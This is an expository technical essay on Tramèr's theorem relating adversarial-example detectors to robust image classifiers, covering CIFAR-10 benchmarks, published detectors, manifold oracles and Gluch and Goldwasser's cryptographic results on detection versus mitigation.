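Suppose that the detector does not fail on a natural image x of a cat, and that an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

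d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of the original, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be "cat" too. The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector does not fail. It is at least as accurate as the detector on natural images, because it copies every label the detector gives.

The search makes the classifier impractical. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in an image can take nine brightness levels, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted images.

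The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits of 000, the result is not a valid codeword, so the receiver can tell that an error occurred. But the receiver can correct only one flip, because 010 is closest to 000, while 011 is closest to 111. Natural images correspond to codewords, and the search in step 2 corresponds to finding a nearby codeword.

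The theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors, such as a proven trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on certain tasks. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy must have a robust risk of at least β at distance ε, then every detector with that accuracy must have a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives ε/2 instead of 2ε, which must be a slip, since the theorem halves the distance when it goes from detector to classifier.

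### A 90% detector at 8/255

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a defence classifies 90% of images correctly under every change of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The second is that a defence that may reject inputs achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best known classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, although it sounds more modest.

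Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks, lists a best robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, for a model with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The same model still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). RobustBench gives no figure at 4/255, but the model's accuracy there must lie between those two numbers. The 2021 work behind the 79% figure is listed with 88.50% clean accuracy and 64.58% at 8/255, so about 40% of the loss had already occurred by 4/255. If today's best model follows the same pattern, it would score about 86% at 4/255.

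A claim of 90% at 4/255 would therefore still be a record, but by about 4 points instead of 11. The amount of training data also matters, because the theorem's classifier needs no more data than the detector. The leading model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, so a detector that reached 90% using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be much more surprising.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained that model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. This is partly because some attacks within this budget change what the picture shows. Using the judgements of three team members and GPT-4, they concluded that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their model no longer fitted the original label. A classifier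 is marked wrong for giving such an image its new, sensible label, but a detector may reject the image without penalty.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can build a robust detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector labels an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it, and otherwise rejects it.

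If an attacker moves a cat image x a distance of at most ε to x̂, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 of x labels the halfway point "cat". If it labels x̂ "dog", the detector finds two different labels within ε/2 of x̂ and rejects it. This argument needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and max norms. It can fail for the L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, because an odd number of pixels can't be split evenly.

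The converse lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects natural images that lie within ε/2 of a differently labelled input. Today's best classifier has an estimated robust accuracy of 86% at 4/255. The resulting detector would have a robust accuracy of about 86% at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the classifier alone. But its accuracy on clean images would fall from 93.68% to about 86%, because it would reject roughly 8% of natural images that the classifier labels correctly.

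Checking every input within ε/2 is again impractical. A certified classifier, which can prove that its label is constant within some distance of an input, can approximate this check, but it may reject a safe image because it fails to find a proof.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply a version of this rule in *Two Heads are Better than One*. Their defence rejects inputs close to the decision boundary and adapts its model to the unlabelled test inputs, some of which may be attacked. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy with rejection of 73.9% at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. Under Tramèr's theorem, a better comparison is the 79% that a classifier had reached at 4/255. The defence's 73.9% is below that, so it is believable, although the comparison is rough because the defence learns from the test inputs.

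### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the same comparison to 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: natural images that the classifier gets wrong, natural images that the detector rejects, and attacks that the detector misses. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested against L2 perturbations of up to 4.0, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2.0, where the best known classifier had 10%. The estimate is a lower bound, because one image can count toward more than one of the error rates.

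These are the results for detectors from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (max norm) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (max norm) | at least 81% | 59% |
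| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (max norm) | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art, but the margin was only 4 points for Grosse and colleagues, 7 points for Feinman and colleagues, and 2 points for one ImageNet detector (7% against 5%).

One MNIST detector was reported to miss at most 5% of attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9. This cannot hold for all attacks, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes this large can usually substitute a genuine digit of another class, which the detector has to accept.

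Most of the 14 papers had tested only ready-made attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as worst-case estimates. Many of the researchers, including Ma and colleagues, had not claimed that their results would hold in the worst case. The comparison is therefore best read as testing whether a detection rate could also hold against an adaptive attacker. A rate that implies a record-breaking robust classifier probably could not, and stronger attacks did later break many of these detectors.

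Figures for certified defences rest on proof, so weak attacks cannot inflate them. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both perturbation sizes were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close, but they come from only one classifier and one detector. Tramèr adds that the theorem means less here, since anyone with unlimited computing time can certify a robust classifier by checking every nearby input.

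### A perfect manifold oracle

The theorem also shows how much information a detector based on the data manifold would need. Suppose an oracle identifies exactly which images lie on the manifold, but not what they show. Suppose also that natural images of different classes are always more than δ apart.

With the oracle, one labelled example per class can be enough to label the whole manifold. A path that starts at a labelled photograph of a cat and moves between on-manifold images in steps no longer than δ stays within the cat class, because every other class is more than δ away. One label per class is therefore enough if such paths reach every cat image and the same holds for the other classes.

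We can then build a detector that rejects any image off the manifold and gives every other image the label found by this search. If an attacker moves a natural cat image by at most δ, the result is either off the manifold, so the detector rejects it, or on the manifold and still a cat. The detector therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% at δ. If the labels came from an ordinary neural network instead, the network could still make mistakes on the manifold.

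By the theorem, the defender also has a classifier that is robust at δ/2. It finds the on-manifold image nearest to the input and returns that image's label. If the attacked image is within δ/2 of the original, the nearest on-manifold image is at most δ/2 from the attacked image, so it is within δ of the original and belongs to the same class. Defense-GAN attempts an approximate version of this, with a generator in place of the true manifold.

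If the classes in CIFAR-10 were 3 apart in L2 distance, for example, this classifier would correctly classify every image perturbed by up to 1.5. The best classifier that Tramèr tested had a robust accuracy of 30% at 1.45. A learned manifold accurate enough for perfect detection would thus allow a level of robustness that robust classifiers are far from reaching.

Learning the manifold may be harder than learning a robust classifier. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's PLANES dataset, the two classes are parallel squares a distance of 2 apart. A classifier that separates them with the plane halfway between is robust to any change smaller than 1. This classifier doesn't depend on where the squares end, but a manifold detector does.

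A practical detector also has to accept slightly noisy photographs, which an exact oracle would reject, and ordinary camera noise can move an image further than an optimised attack does. If the detector accepts images that far from the manifold, the classifier behind it has to label every image within that distance correctly, which is robust classification again at a smaller distance.

### Where the theorem does not apply

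The proof does not rule out detecting attackers who are unaware of the detector. It applies only to detectors that handle every input within ε of a natural one. A detector that recognises the traces of a few common attacks can catch nearly all the inputs those attacks produce and still accept many other misclassified images. Building a classifier from it would fail, because the search in step 2 could return one of those images.

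The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches do not have one. If a patch may cover one small square, an attacker can alter the top left corner of a photograph in one step and the bottom right corner in another, but no single allowed patch covers both changes.

The largest gap is the amount of computation required. Tramèr argues that this probably matters little for natural images, because data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. Adversarial training, for instance, can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated that training a model to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data, which suggests that computing power is also a serious limit. However, the theorem's classifier uses its extra computation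 after training, to search around an input, and nobody has shown that this kind of computation makes robust classification easy.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) describes a specially constructed two-class task for which a highly robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can find even a slightly robust one in a reasonable time. Tramèr's theorem does not rule out a fast detector for such a task, since that would imply only a slow robust classifier. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural and points out that human vision is both fast and robust on photographs.

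A detector can also be secure because attackers have limited computing power. Under the theorem, a detector fails if a harmful input exists, even if no attacker could find it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) builds a detector that only has to stop attackers with realistic computing power. It rejects inputs without a valid digital signature, which in practice only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge a signature with a tiny change to the input, but a realistic attacker would have to change a fixed fraction of it. Tramèr's exhaustive search might find the forgeries and return their wrong labels, so this detector does not yield a robust classifier. The method also doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because they carry no such signature.

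### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, limit everyone's computing power from the start. A trainer publishes a model, an attacker who has seen it submits an input of any kind, and a defender responds. There is no perturbation budget. They compare two kinds of defence:

- In defence by detection, the defender must flag the input whenever the published model gets it wrong.
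- In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input.

For classification, they prove that either defence can be turned into the other with little overhead. A defender with a detector can return the model's label together with the detector's flag. A defender who can mitigate computes a new label and flags the input if the new label differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the new label is correct, a different label from the model must be wrong.

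Gluch and Goldwasser's result is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it does not show that an efficient detector gives an efficient robust classifier. Their mitigating defender may still flag inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to label every input.

Sometimes neither robust detection nor robust classification is possible. A later version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, gives an example. Each natural input contains a public encryption key, an unencrypted bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The true label is the bit that was encrypted, so a model can classify every natural input correctly by reading the unencrypted one. An attacker encrypts a random bit and writes another, independent random bit unencrypted beside it. The two bits differ half the time, and the model is then wrong. A defender who could tell that they differed, or recover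 the correct label, would have broken the encryption.

Detection and mitigation come apart in generative tasks, where one input can have many correct answers. Two correct answers may differ, so a disagreement between the defender and the model no longer proves that the model is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. It works roughly as follows:

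1. Every question has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher.
2. A model that has trained on K samples can answer questions only up to about level K.
3. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it reaches one that the model cannot answer.
4. Half of all natural questions are encrypted, and the attacker submits the hard question in that form, so the defender cannot see its level or tell it from a natural one.

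With K = 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 2,000 rounds. The defender can't detect the attack, even with vastly more samples than the model trained on. But the attacker can only reach questions just beyond the model's ability, so a defender with on the order of √K fresh samples, or about a thousand, can answer them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets the defender answer a question without learning how hard it was.

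The proof assumes secure encryption of this kind, unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. The task is also highly artificial, and Gluch and Goldwasser do not show that ordinary text or image generation has the same structure.
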